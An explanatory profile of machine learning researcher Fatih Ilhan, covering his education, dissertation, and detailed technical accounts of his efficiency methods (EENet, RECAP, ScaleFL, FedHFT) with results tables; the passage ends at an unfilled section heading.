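# Fatih Ilhan: research at Georgia Tech on efficient deep learning and LLM safety

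## Education, doctorate and current work

Fatih Ilhan is a machine learning researcher at Apple. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) under Professor Ling Liu, who works on large distributed computer systems. He studies how to run and train neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, when memory, computing power or time is limited. He led the work on EENet and RECAP, which save time and memory on a single machine, and on ScaleFL and FedHFT, which train a shared model across devices of unequal power. Over the same years, he co-authored a series of papers, led by Tiansheng Huang, on keeping language models safe when their users train them further.

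### Bilkent and DataBoss

According to his website, Ilhan earned a bachelor's degree in 2019 and a master's in 2021, both in electrical and electronics engineering, from Bilkent University in Ankara. Süleyman Serdar Kozat supervised his master's, and the two wrote several papers on data that arrive over time. In *Modeling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes with Randomized Kernels*, Ilhan and Kozat (2020) modelled events that trigger others nearby, as earthquakes trigger aftershocks, and loosened the usual assumption that this influence fades with distance along a bell curve. In *Markovian RNN*, Ilhan, Karaahmetoglu and colleagues (2020) built a forecasting network for time series that switch between regimes, such as economic expansion and recession. The network has separate weights for each regime and continually updates its estimate of which one applies. Ilhan's master's thesis, *Nonstationary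 time series prediction with Markovian switching recurrent neural networks* (İlhan, 2021), presents the same model and compares it with a wider range of forecasting methods.

He also spent two years as a software engineer at a startup, DataBoss Analytics. He mentions the job in Georgia Tech's *TA Spotlight*, an undated interview from the fourth year of his doctorate, but doesn't say when he held it. At least part of it probably overlapped with his master's degree, because he and Kozat both list DataBoss alongside the university as an affiliation on the two papers they first posted in March and June 2020.

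Ilhan worked with Selim Furkan Tekin in Ankara and continued to do so at Georgia Tech. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2020 paper on crime prediction that they wrote together, and Tekin is also a co-author on many of the Georgia Tech papers, on both efficiency and safety.

### Georgia Tech and IBM

Ilhan has not published his start date at Georgia Tech. He finished his master's thesis in July 2021 and defended his doctorate in November 2025, a little over four years later.

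Liu's research interests cover everything Ilhan worked on at Georgia Tech, so a student of hers could work on both efficiency and safety without changing adviser, group or co-authors. On her Georgia Tech faculty page, *Ling Liu*, she gives her field as distributed data-intensive systems, which spread the storage and processing of large amounts of data over many machines. She lists "Efficient and Trustworthy AI systems and algorithms" among her main interests. Her selection of five recent publications includes RECAP, which Ilhan led, and Booster, one of the safety papers led by Huang.

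Ilhan spent his summers as a research scientist intern with the Hybrid Cloud Systems group at IBM Research. A hybrid cloud combines an organisation's own machines with rented ones. Gong Su, of IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, co-authored ScaleFL and RECAP and later sat on Ilhan's doctoral committee.

In machine learning, the person named first on a paper has usually done most of the work, so the order of names is a rough guide to who did what. In dblp's entries up to April 2025, Ilhan is first on ScaleFL, EENet and RECAP. On the language-model safety papers that Huang led, Ilhan is third, after Huang and Sihao Hu.

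From his first year onward, Ilhan was a teaching assistant for CS 6675, Advanced Internet Systems and Applications, a course in Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science. He was its head assistant for four semesters. Ilhan writes that Georgia Tech named him Head TA of the Year in 2025. The programme for that spring's prizes, Georgia Tech's *TA & Future Faculty Awards Ceremony* (2025), lists him among six Outstanding Online Head Teaching Assistants, from whom a committee chose the institute-wide winner, but it does not name the winner.

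Georgia Tech announced that he would defend his thesis on 13 November 2025. Its *Fall Commencement* (2025) lists him among the doctoral candidates in computer science for the ceremony on 11 December.

### The vocabulary of his research

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are correct on a large set of examples.

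*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer. It takes computing time whenever anyone uses the model, so small savings add up. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning usually needs far more memory than inference, because the computer must store the weights and, for each weight it is adjusting, a record of which way and how far to move it.

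An *early exit* is a small classifier (a component that sorts inputs into categories) placed partway through a network. It reduces the computation needed for inference because it can answer easy inputs without running the remaining layers. For example, a network might recognize a dog in a sharp photograph after a third of its layers but need all of them for a blurred one. An early exit makes more mistakes than the final classifier because it works from cruder information, so someone has to decide how high its confidence must be for its answer to be accepted.

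*Self-distillation* reduces those mistakes by training a network's earlier exits to imitate the predictions of its final exit. A June 2023 Georgia Tech news article, *Breakthrough Scaling Approach Cuts Cost, Improves Accuracy of Training DNN Models*, compares the final exit to a teacher and the earlier ones to students. The imitation helps because a prediction carries more information than a label alone. For example, "dog, 80 per cent; wolf, 15 per cent" gives the earlier exit information about which animals look alike.

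*Federated learning* trains one shared model across many devices, called *clients*, while their data, such as the photographs or messages on a phone, stays on the device. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, and the server merges the updates into a new shared model for the next round. The method works best when the clients are about equally powerful, but phones, sensors and small servers differ in power, and a device too weak to hold the model cannot take part.

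Two other techniques reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. *Pruning* removes the weights that matter least to a network's output, which leaves a smaller network to store and train. A *LoRA adapter* is a pair of small matrices (grids of numbers) that a developer trains in place of a large weight matrix, which stays frozen. Suppose the frozen matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The adapter could consist of a 4,096 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,096 matrix A. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + BA. Only the 65,536 numbers in A and B change during training, 1/256 as many as in W.

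In the safety papers, *safety alignment* is training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. *Harmful fine-tuning* is fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples, which weakens a model's safety alignment. It matters most to companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. To measure the damage, researchers give the model a set of harmful prompts and use a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. The *harmful score* is the share of answers labelled unsafe, so 200 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts give a score of 20 per cent. A lower score is safer, but a model that refused every request would score zero, so the score means little without a measure of how well the model still does its ordinary task. Any errors the classifier makes also affect the score.

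### The dissertation

The dissertation is titled *Resource-Adaptive Efficiency Optimizations for Large Vision and Language Models*. Liu chaired the seven-member committee. Greg Eisenhauer, Yingyan Celine Lin, Calton Pu and Kishore Ramachandran were also from Georgia Tech, Lakshmish Ramaswamy was from the University of Georgia, and Su was from IBM.

Ilhan's abstract in *PhD Defense by Fatih ILHAN* starts from the problem that large pretrained models need a great deal of memory, computation, power and network capacity to fine-tune and run, while devices at the edge of a network, such as phones, differ in how much of each they have. He calls methods that fit the work to the resources available on each device "resource-adaptive".

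He claims two contributions to inference. One is EENet, a scheduler that decides when a network with early exits should stop, given the time available. The other extends EENet to several machines by splitting the model at its exits, so that a small device can run the first part and pass only the harder inputs to a bigger machine.

The other concerns long inputs. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a list of numbers for each token. These intermediate representations grow with the length of the text and can fill a computer's memory when a document is long. Ilhan's method, which he calls "attention-aware", compacts the representations at individual layers and expands them again afterwards. Attention is the part of a model that weighs how much each token bears on the others, so judging by the name, those weights guide what the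 method condenses. The abstract has no figures for the savings or for any loss of accuracy, and none of his selected publications has compaction in its title, so this is the least documented part of the dissertation.

On fine-tuning he claims three contributions:

- ScaleFL, which gives each client in federated learning a version of the shared model cut to its capacity
- FedHFT, which fine-tunes large models across clients by means of adapters, with different mixtures for different groups of clients
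- RECAP, which alternates between pruning and fine-tuning so that a large model fits in less memory

Ilhan does not mention safety alignment or harmful fine-tuning in the dissertation abstract. He cites privacy as a reason for leaving data on clients' own devices, and he asks that efficient models perform "reliably across diverse contexts". By then Booster had appeared as an oral presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in the field. The omission is weak evidence about his interests, because a dissertation normally collects the work that the candidate led, and Huang led the safety papers.

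### Apple

Ilhan does not say when he started at Apple. On the same page, he refers to his doctorate as finished, so his description of the job dates from late 2025 at the earliest.

He describes his current focus as "on-device machine learning optimization techniques and mobile-cloud hybrid computing". On-device machine learning runs the model on the user's phone or laptop. This avoids network delays and can keep personal data off a company's servers, but the model has much less memory and power than it would in a data centre. Mobile-cloud hybrid computing splits the work between the phone and remote servers.

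Both subjects closely continue his doctoral work. In 2023 he was first author of a short conference paper on splitting a network's inference among a device, a nearby server and the cloud. EENet's extension to several machines follows the same plan. He has not said which Apple products or models he works on, if any.

### Stated aims

Ilhan's stated aim is fair access to AI. In 2023, shortly before presenting ScaleFL, he told Georgia Tech that federated learning "should promote equitable AI practice" by adapting to clients with limited capacity. He said that clients' computing resources vary widely in most real uses, which excludes weaker clients from any task that needs a large model. In the later *TA Spotlight* interview, he described his research more generally as efficient algorithms and systems "to facilitate democratized and equitable usage of AI".

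"Equitable" here refers narrowly to whether the owner of a cheap phone can contribute to a shared model and get a usable one back. Researchers on fairness in machine learning more often ask whether a model treats social groups alike, and Ilhan does not discuss that in his remarks. A method could meet his standard and still produce a biased model, or one that answers dangerous requests. The two concerns overlap somewhat, though, because when weak devices drop out of training, their owners' data drop out too, and the shared model may then serve those people worse.

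In his biography, Ilhan lists "AI safety" among the topics on which he has "worked and collaborated", along with distillation for language models and multi-agent AI. General searches on his name found no statement by him alone on AI risk or safety.

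## Speed and memory measured on single machines

EENet speeds up inference, and RECAP reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. Ilhan tested both on an eight-core processor (CPU) and an Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range graphics card (GPU).

### How EENet picks an exit

In *Adaptive Deep Neural Network Inference Optimization with EENet*, Ilhan, Chow and colleagues (2023) study how high the confidence at an exit must be before the network stops, which earlier designers had mostly decided by rule of thumb. They presented the paper at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024.

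They first add exits to a trained network and fine-tune all of them together. Training tries to reduce this number, the loss:

L = Σ γₖ ℓₖ + α Σ KL(pₙ ‖ pₖ)

Here k is the exit's number, from 1 to n, and ℓₖ is that exit's ordinary classification loss, which grows as the exit assigns less probability to the right answer. The weight γₖ = k / (n(n + 1)) makes later exits count for more, so in a network with four exits, the last counts four times as much as the first.

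The second sum is the self-distillation term, and it covers every exit except the last. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an early exit's probabilities pₖ lie from the final exit's probabilities pₙ:

KL(pₙ ‖ pₖ) = τ² Σ pₙ log(pₙ / pₖ)

This sum runs over the categories. Setting the temperature τ above 1 first flattens both sets of probabilities, so the small ones matter more. Suppose the final exit gives dog 80 per cent, wolf 15 and cat 5, while an early exit gives 60, 20 and 20. The divergence is about 0.12 when τ is 1, and it would be zero if the two sets matched. The constant α sets the weight given to this imitation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, self-distillation added about one point of accuracy at the tightest time budget and almost nothing at the loosest.

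The team then leaves the network alone, runs it on validation data (examples kept out of training) and stores every exit's predictions. From these it computes three measures of confidence:

- The maximum score is the highest probability the exit gives to any category, 0.60 for the early exit above.
- The entropy measure is 1 when the exit is certain and 0 when it splits its probability evenly. The early exit above gets 0.14.
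- Agreement is the share of exits so far that chose the most popular category. If two of the first three exits chose "dog", it is two-thirds.

Earlier methods each used one measure. EENet's *exit score* combines all three measures with the probability of each category and the scores from earlier exits in a weighted sum, clipped to between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights so that the score estimates the chance that the exit's answer is right. The category probabilities help because a network's confidence can be consistently low for some categories. On CIFAR-100, correct answers for lizards and foxes often had maximum scores below 0.7. EENet learned to give those images high exit scores, whereas a rule based only on the maximum would keep them in the network longer than necessary.

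A second small network, the *exit-assignment function*, gives each input a probability of leaving at each exit. Its training favours exits with high scores and adds a penalty proportional to |B − C| / B, where B is the time budget per input and C is the average time the current assignments would take. The penalty is therefore the same for unused time as for an equal overrun.

EENet sets the exit thresholds last. If the assignment probabilities average 40 per cent at the first exit, EENet ranks the validation inputs by their scores there, lets the top 40 per cent exit and uses the lowest score among them as the threshold. It repeats this at each later exit with the inputs that remain, and the final exit accepts all remaining inputs. Inference then requires only the thresholds and the exit scores.

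DenseNet121, the network in the CIFAR-100 experiments, reaches its four exits after 2.49, 5.30, 9.53 and 10.20 milliseconds (ms). If 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of inputs leave at each, the average time is

0.4 × 2.49 + 0.3 × 5.30 + 0.2 × 9.53 + 0.1 × 10.20 ≈ 5.5 ms

That fits a budget of 6 ms. A different budget changes the penalty and the thresholds but not the network's own weights, so a developer has to retrain only the scheduler, which took less than five minutes in the CIFAR experiments. MAML-stop, a competing method that learns when to stop while the network trains, requires retraining the whole network for each budget.

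However, the budget limits only the average time. One input in ten in this example still takes 10.20 ms, and a run of hard inputs would raise the average. Ilhan and colleagues suggest switching between schedulers as the remaining time changes. When they tested this on CIFAR-100 with a 6.75 ms budget, the average rose from 6.61 to 6.74 ms with no gain in accuracy. The scheduler had time to spare in that test, so the result provides little evidence of how well switching works when inputs are harder than expected.

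### Where EENet gained

The table gives the result at the tightest budget for each task. In Cityscapes, a network labels every pixel of a street scene, and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In SST-2, the network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and in AgNews it sorts news items into four classes.

| Task and network | Budget (full network's time) | Full network | EENet | Nearest rival |
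|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 2.5 ms (4.7) | 93.90 | 88.90 | 88.76 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 6 ms (10.2) | 75.08 | 69.57 | 69.00 |
| ImageNet, MSDNet35 | 75 ms (195.1) | 74.60 | 69.88 | 69.76 |
| Cityscapes, HRNet-W48 | 15 ms (131.6) | 80.90 | 70.30 | 68.35 |
| SST-2, BERT-base | 100 ms (189.9) | 92.36 | 91.58 | 88.15 |
| AgNews, BERT-base | 100 ms (189.9) | 93.98 | 93.45 | 93.00 |

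On SST-2, EENet nearly halves the average time while scoring less than a point below the full network and 3.43 points above its nearest rival. On ImageNet it leads by 0.12 points, which is smaller than the ±0.15 spread in its own result, and its CIFAR-10 lead is also within the spread. The experiments therefore give no good reason to prefer the learned scheduler on those two tasks to a rule based on the highest probability.

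The exit times may explain this. MSDNet35 reaches its first exit after about 59 ms and its second after 123 ms, so to average 75 ms, about three-quarters of the images must leave at the first exit under any rule. On CIFAR-10 the share is about nine-tenths. BERT-base reaches its second exit after 91 ms, so a scheduler allowed 100 ms can send almost every sentence there.

The three fixed-rule methods didn't have that freedom. Two of them came with no guidance on thresholds, so Ilhan and colleagues assumed for all three that the share of inputs leaving would change by a constant ratio from one exit to the next (a geometric distribution). Part of EENet's lead on SST-2 probably comes from this assumption. The AgNews results also suggest this, since MAML-stop, which learns where to stop, came within half a point of EENet, while the best fixed rule trailed by almost eight points. EENet seems to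 help most when the budget allows a real choice of exits.

### How RECAP saves memory

*Resource-Efficient Transformer Pruning for Finetuning of Large Models* (Ilhan, Su and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of GPU memory during fine-tuning. The GPU has to hold the model's weights, a gradient for each weight it trains (which way and how steeply the loss changes with that weight), the optimiser's running averages of those gradients, and the intermediate outputs of the layers. In the paper's set-up, the first three take 12 bytes per weight. For ViT-huge, an image model with 632 million weights, that is about 7.6 of the 8 gigabytes that full fine-tuning took.

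Pruning the model first would save memory, but it removes weights before training has revealed which ones the task needs. Pruning after fine-tuning gives better results, but the full model must fit on the GPU to begin with. RECAP alternates between the two operations:

1. The CPU holds the full model in main memory. It estimates the importance of each group of weights from 100 training examples and prunes the least important groups. A group is one attention head or one hidden unit, so a smaller, ordinary network remains.
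2. The CPU chooses which of the remaining weights to train: an eighth of them in the image experiments and half in the text experiments.
3. The GPU loads the pruned model and trains only the chosen weights, for two passes through the data.
4. The CPU copies the new values into the full model, and the cycle restarts.

The experiments used five cycles. Each cycle prunes the full model afresh, so a head left out of one cycle can return in the next.

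The first step uses *Taylor importance*, an estimate of how much the loss would change if a weight θ became zero. For a group of weights it is

Σ (θ × ∂L/∂θ)²

A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.0004, and a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 contributes 0.01, so the larger weight is safer to remove.

The second step uses *Fisher information*, which measures how much the model's predictions change when a weight moves slightly. Formally, it is the average squared derivative of the log-probability that the model gives to an output, taken over inputs and over the model's own predicted outputs. Moving the weight by a small amount δ shifts the predictions by a divergence of about δ² times its Fisher information. RECAP uses a cheaper approximation from the same kind of small sample:

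Σ (∂ log p / ∂θ)²

This formula does not include the weight's current size. A weight of zero has no Taylor importance because removing it changes nothing, but its Fisher information may be high, which makes it worth training. FedHFT, Ilhan's method for fine-tuning across clients, also uses Fisher information.

Training only some of the weights saves memory and keeps the cycle from settling on one pruned structure too soon. If the GPU trained every weight it received, those weights would grow more important and the CPU would prune the same other weights each time. Without this restriction, the pruned structure of one language model stopped changing at about the third cycle, according to the supplement to *Resource-Efficient Transformer Pruning for Finetuning of Large Models*. With half of ViT-base pruned, choosing weights by Fisher information gave 83.33 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared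 with 80.21 per cent for choosing them at random.

### What the memory saving cost

According to the abstract, RECAP cuts GPU memory by up to 65 per cent. The table compares RECAP with full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters; each cell gives memory in megabytes, then the score.

| Model and task | Share pruned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, CIFAR-100 | 33% | 1,200; 91.84 | 480; 86.43 | 431; 88.34 |
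| ViT-large, CIFAR-100 | 33% | 3,854; 94.12 | 1,564; 90.81 | 1,251; 91.93 |
| ViT-huge, CIFAR-100 | 33% | 7,984; 94.55 | 2,840; 92.49 | 2,483; 92.78 |
| Mask2Former (Swin-large), Cityscapes | 33% | 6,092; 82.69 | 2,640; 79.15 | 3,647; 79.50 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 50% | 1,553; 93.23 | not reported | 702; 92.20 |

The cuts for the three ViT models are 64, 68 and 69 per cent, so the headline figure slightly understates them for the larger two. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.8 to 3.5 points, with the smallest loss in the largest model. ViT-base lost 5.9 points on TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 categories. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy far more, and with two-thirds of ViT-base removed, its CIFAR-100 accuracy dropped to 72.90 per cent.

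Pruning reduced the memory use of Mask2Former, which labels the regions of an image, by only 40 per cent. Ilhan and colleagues explain that the model's images are large, so intermediate outputs take up most of its memory, and pruning shrinks these outputs less than the rest.

RECAP's 65 per cent memory saving is relative to full fine-tuning. Someone short of memory would probably use LoRA instead. Compared with LoRA, RECAP used 10 to 20 per cent less memory on the ViT models and scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher, but it needed 38 per cent more memory on Mask2Former. Unlike LoRA, RECAP also makes the model smaller, so it takes fewer resources to run afterwards.

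### Later work on both problems

When EENet and RECAP came out, researchers could still test such methods mainly on image classifiers and BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights. Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved to models that generate text, where early exits have proved harder to use.

Newer language models seem to have fewer layers that can be skipped. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an idealised rule that knows in advance how closely each layer's output matches the last layer's. On a general knowledge test, with the accuracy loss kept to about five points, the rule could skip 4.7 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 7B but only 0.2 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The highest figure among the six models was 7.3 per cent, for OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model. Unlike EENet's networks, these models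 were not trained with early exits, so the result applies more to adding exits to a finished model than to EENet's method.

Early exits are harder to use in text generation because each layer stores information about every token in a key-value cache, which the model uses to process later tokens. A token that exits early leaves gaps in the cache for the layers it skipped. *River-LLM* (2026) identifies these gaps as the main bottleneck and puts the theoretical speed-up for a small Llama model at up to 3.3 times if exits could work token by token.

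Small errors also build up over a long answer. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), three models each answered 60 arithmetic problems correctly when run in full, but only 10 to 28 of them with early exits. The early-exit runs used the configuration that best reproduced the full models' tokens. In the same study, setting the exit threshold separately for each deployment, based on its own traffic, raised the share of early exits by up to 59 percentage points, which supports one of EENet's premises.

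Memory-efficient fine-tuning has developed mostly around adapters. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (Li and Bhaskara, 2025) names LoRA and sparse fine-tuning, which trains a chosen subset of weights, as the two widely adopted approaches. RECAP's second step is a form of sparse fine-tuning. *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (Toktassyn and Park, 2026) compares five ways to fine-tune vision models on consumer GPUs. Three are LoRA or its variants, and none prunes the model.

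Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combine pruning with LoRA in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, the most direct successor to RECAP. They estimate the importance of weights from the gradients of the LoRA adapters alone, so the GPU never computes gradients for the full weights. They report memory use of 476 MB for BERT-base with half its weights pruned, against 702 MB for RECAP. They also extend the method to models with seven billion weights, over ten times the size of any that Ilhan and colleagues tested.

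Their comparison with RECAP is less reliable than it looks. The 702 MB matches the figure in RECAP's own table, so they probably copied it, but they trained with 16-bit numbers while RECAP mostly used 32-bit ones. That difference alone could account for much of the gap. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, they list RECAP at 56.56 and their own method at 57.23, but the RECAP paper reports 57.67.

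Other researchers have used Fisher information to save memory. The method in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts by training every weight and gradually freezes some of them. Memory use on one vision model settled at 3.97 GB instead of 5.56 GB, but it first peaked at 5.78 GB, so a GPU too small for full fine-tuning couldn't start the training. RECAP avoids this initial peak because it never loads the full model onto the GPU.

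### Deployed devices

A timing from one machine is a poor guide to speed on a phone, whose processor slows down when it is hot, low on power or busy with other programs. Guan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *UniExit*, ran EENet on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. EENet met most of its deadlines when the chips were locked at full speed, but it missed many more when they varied the speed every 10 ms, because it relied on exit times measured in advance. Their own system, which predicts the time to the next exit from the chip's current state, still met about 98 per cent of its deadlines on image tasks. The test was somewhat unfair to EENet, which Ilhan and colleagues designed to meet an average budget rather than a deadline for every input, but many real devices do face such deadlines.

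Speed gains also depend on how many requests a machine handles at once. In *TIDE* (2026), early exits on a single data-centre GPU raised one language model's throughput by 6.6 per cent with one request at a time but lowered it by 16.3 per cent with eight.

RECAP's memory savings depend on the desktop having separate CPU and GPU memory. On a Jetson board, as on most phones, the CPU and GPU share one memory, so the full model that RECAP keeps on the CPU would take space from the GPU. For ViT-base, that copy and its optimiser averages take up roughly 690 MB. With RECAP's 431 MB, the total would be about 1,120 MB, close to the 1,200 MB of full fine-tuning. Rewriting the program to avoid storing the same weights twice would reduce that total.

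## Training across simulated networks of unequal devices

In federated learning, ScaleFL cuts the shared model down to fit weaker clients, while FedHFT gives every client the whole model but has each client train only a small adapter. Ilhan tested both with simulated clients, so the results are better evidence of how well the models learn than of how the methods would run on real phones.

### How ScaleFL fits a model to each client

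In FedAvg, the standard method, every client trains the same model and their updates are averaged, so the weakest client limits the model's size unless the organiser leaves that client out. *ScaleFL* (Ilhan, Su and Liu, 2023) avoids this choice by sorting clients into levels according to their resources. The experiments use four levels, with models about 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the full model's size, measured in either weights or arithmetic operations.

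HeteroFL, an earlier method, meets such budgets by making each layer narrower, which leaves weak clients with a thin model as deep as the original. ScaleFL also cuts the depth, by ending the network at an early exit. For each level, it tries a grid of possible cuts and picks the most even one that fits the budget:

minimise |s_d − s_w|, subject to |cost(s_d, s_w) / (r × full cost) − 1| ≤ ε

Here s_d and s_w are the shares of depth and width that remain, r is the level's target share of the full model's resource use, and ε is the tolerance, set to 0.1 in the experiments. Ilhan and his co-authors reason that a model needs both depth and width, because deep networks extract complex features while wide ones capture a greater variety of simple features.

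ResNet110, an image network, has 1.73 million weights and needs 253.1 million operations per image. Its smallest version keeps 66 per cent of the depth and 70 per cent of the width, which leaves 0.21 million weights (12 per cent) and 83.4 million operations (33 per cent). Narrowing a layer's input and output to 70 per cent leaves 0.7² = 49 per cent of its weights and operations. Dropping the last third of the layers removes a larger share of the weights than of the operations, because those layers hold roughly three-quarters of the weights but perform only about a third of the operations. About 0.25 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12 of the weights therefore remain, compared with about 0.66 × 0.49 ≈ 0.32 of the operations.

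This affects the comparison with HeteroFL, because the experiments match the methods by number of weights. A version of ResNet110 cut only in width to 0.21 million weights needs just 28.0 million operations. That version and ScaleFL's small version both took about 28 ms per image on a CPU. With EfficientNet-B4, the network used in the ImageNet tests, ScaleFL's smallest version took 103.9 ms and the width-only version took 59.5 ms. With BERT, ScaleFL's version was faster, at 15.3 ms against 32.9 ms.

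After each round, the server has to merge models of different sizes. Each narrower model keeps the top-left block of every weight matrix, so the small models sit inside the large ones. The server averages each weight over the set S of clients that trained it in that round:

new w = (1/|S|) Σ wₖ

Suppose four clients, one from each level, return 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for a weight they all hold. The weight's new value is 0.3. If only the largest model contains a weight, the server takes the value from that model's client unchanged.

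Only a quarter of the clients therefore train the weights unique to the full model. Ilhan and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and add self-distillation to each client's training to share more knowledge between the models. But self-distillation trains the earlier exits to match the final one, so it doesn't give the deepest layers any data from weak clients.

### ScaleFL's results in 2023

The CIFAR experiments simulated 100 clients, and the ImageNet and text experiments simulated 50. Each level had an equal share of the clients, and ten clients trained in each round. The parameter α set how unevenly the categories were distributed. At an α of 100 the clients had similar mixtures, and at 1 some had far more of one category than others.

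The table gives the accuracy of the full shared model, except for FedAvg, which trained only the smallest model. FedDF, another competing method, merges different models by training them to imitate the clients' combined predictions on an extra dataset.

| Task and network | α | FedAvg | HeteroFL | FedDF | ScaleFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 100 | 44.26 | 47.12 | 46.99 | 49.94 |
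| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 1 | 42.75 | 42.95 | 44.50 | 44.95 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B4 | 100 | 45.00 | 46.61 | not tested | 48.95 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B4 | 1 | 42.33 | 43.59 | not tested | 46.78 |
| SST-2, BERT | 100 | 79.94 | 88.83 | 88.95 | 88.58 |
| SST-2, BERT | 1 | 70.01 | 82.86 | 82.95 | 83.79 |

ScaleFL leads HeteroFL by 2.3 and 3.2 points on ImageNet. On SST-2 with similar clients, FedDF and HeteroFL produce a slightly better full model than ScaleFL. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of half a point or less may be due to chance, including ScaleFL's lead over FedDF on the uneven CIFAR-100 data.

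The gain is clearer for clients with weak devices, which can only run the smaller models. In the same SST-2 setting, the models that clients could run on their devices averaged 83.72 per cent accuracy with ScaleFL, 77.67 with FedDF and 76.02 with HeteroFL. On AgNews, ScaleFL's second-smallest model was a quarter of the full model's size and ran six times faster, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. This fits Ilhan's stated aim of letting people with cheap devices get a usable model back.

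### How FedHFT shares adapters

*FedHFT* (Ilhan, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained language model, which the clients fine-tune with LoRA adapters. The adapters have rank 32, so for BERT-base the two small matrices are 768 × 32 and 32 × 768.

The clients also differ in their data. One might have mostly positive film reviews and another mostly negative ones, and a single shared adapter has to compromise between them. FedHFT keeps several adapters, one for each cluster of similar clients. The clustering is soft, so a client can belong partly to each cluster. A round works as follows:

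1. The server sends each client a mixture of the adapters. A client that belongs 70, 20 and 10 per cent to three clusters starts from W + 0.7 B₁A₁ + 0.2 B₂A₂ + 0.1 B₃A₃, where W is the frozen weight matrix.
2. The client trains its adapter and the final classifier on its own data.
3. The client masks the less important half of the adapter's output dimensions (rows of the weight matrix) and sends back only the rest. It estimates importance by Fisher information, which it approximates by the size of the adapter's change to each row.
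4. The server merges the updates into each cluster's adapter, weighting them by membership. It then re-estimates the memberships from the updates, using a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points.

For the first five rounds, every client belongs equally to all clusters because early updates are too unstable to sort. After the last round, each client can fine-tune the resulting model once more on its own data.

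In one example, 77 per cent of a client's reviews were positive. A model fine-tuned with plain LoRA labelled a review calling the film *Windtalkers* "nothing but a sticky-sweet soap" as positive, while FedHFT's model correctly labelled it negative. The example shows the kind of error that clustering should prevent, but Ilhan and colleagues chose it to illustrate the method, so it is not independent evidence.

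### What FedHFT saves

The main experiment simulated 50 clients for 20 rounds, with α at 5. The table gives results for BERT-base. Memory is the average per client during training, and traffic is the total each client downloads and uploads, both in gigabytes. MRPC and QQP test whether two sentences mean the same thing, and MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another.

| Measure | FedAvg, full model | ScaleFL | LoRA | FedHFT |
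|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Traffic | 17.76 | 10.95 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CoLA | 49.55 | 49.24 | 49.22 | 52.31 |
| SST-2 | 88.16 | 87.18 | 87.71 | 89.97 |
| MRPC | 73.75 | 72.75 | 73.50 | 75.47 |
| QQP | 78.61 | 78.17 | 79.16 | 81.66 |
| MNLI | 81.60 | 81.66 | 81.47 | 83.31 |
| RTE | 56.23 | 58.90 | 56.40 | 62.74 |
| AgNews | 89.10 | 91.24 | 89.00 | 90.34 |

FedHFT cuts memory use to about a third of FedAvg's and traffic to less than a hundredth. Plain LoRA achieves nearly all of these savings, with the same memory use and 0.20 GB of traffic. FedHFT improves on LoRA mainly in accuracy, by 1.3 to 6.3 points.

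In an ablation, Ilhan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see where the gains come from. On SST-2, adapters alone scored 87.71. Adding clustering raised that to 88.34, adding masking instead raised it to 88.70, and adding both raised it to 89.97. Clustering and masking without adapters scored 90.03, so the adapters lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points. Ilhan and colleagues attribute the benefit of masking to better personalisation. Masking might also remove noise, since the masked changes are the smallest.

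Every FedHFT client in this table had an adapter of the same rank, although the method's name refers to heterogeneous clients. These results therefore reflect unequal data more than unequal devices. In a separate test, Ilhan and colleagues gave clients ranks from 4 to 32, and performance dropped by up to 3 per cent as more clients had low ranks.

FedHFT also gives the server more work. To merge the adapters, the server multiplies each pair into a full-size matrix, adds the updates and splits the result back into two small matrices by singular value decomposition. Merging and clustering together took about 65 seconds per round for BERT-base and 210 for BERT-large. At the 100 megabits per second that Ilhan and colleagues assume, FedAvg's traffic for BERT-base would take about 71 seconds per round and FedHFT's less than one. The server's extra work cancels most of the time saved on communication,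 although training on the client is still about 2.4 times faster. Ilhan and colleagues say that running the server's work in parallel would shorten it.

### ScaleFL against stronger baselines

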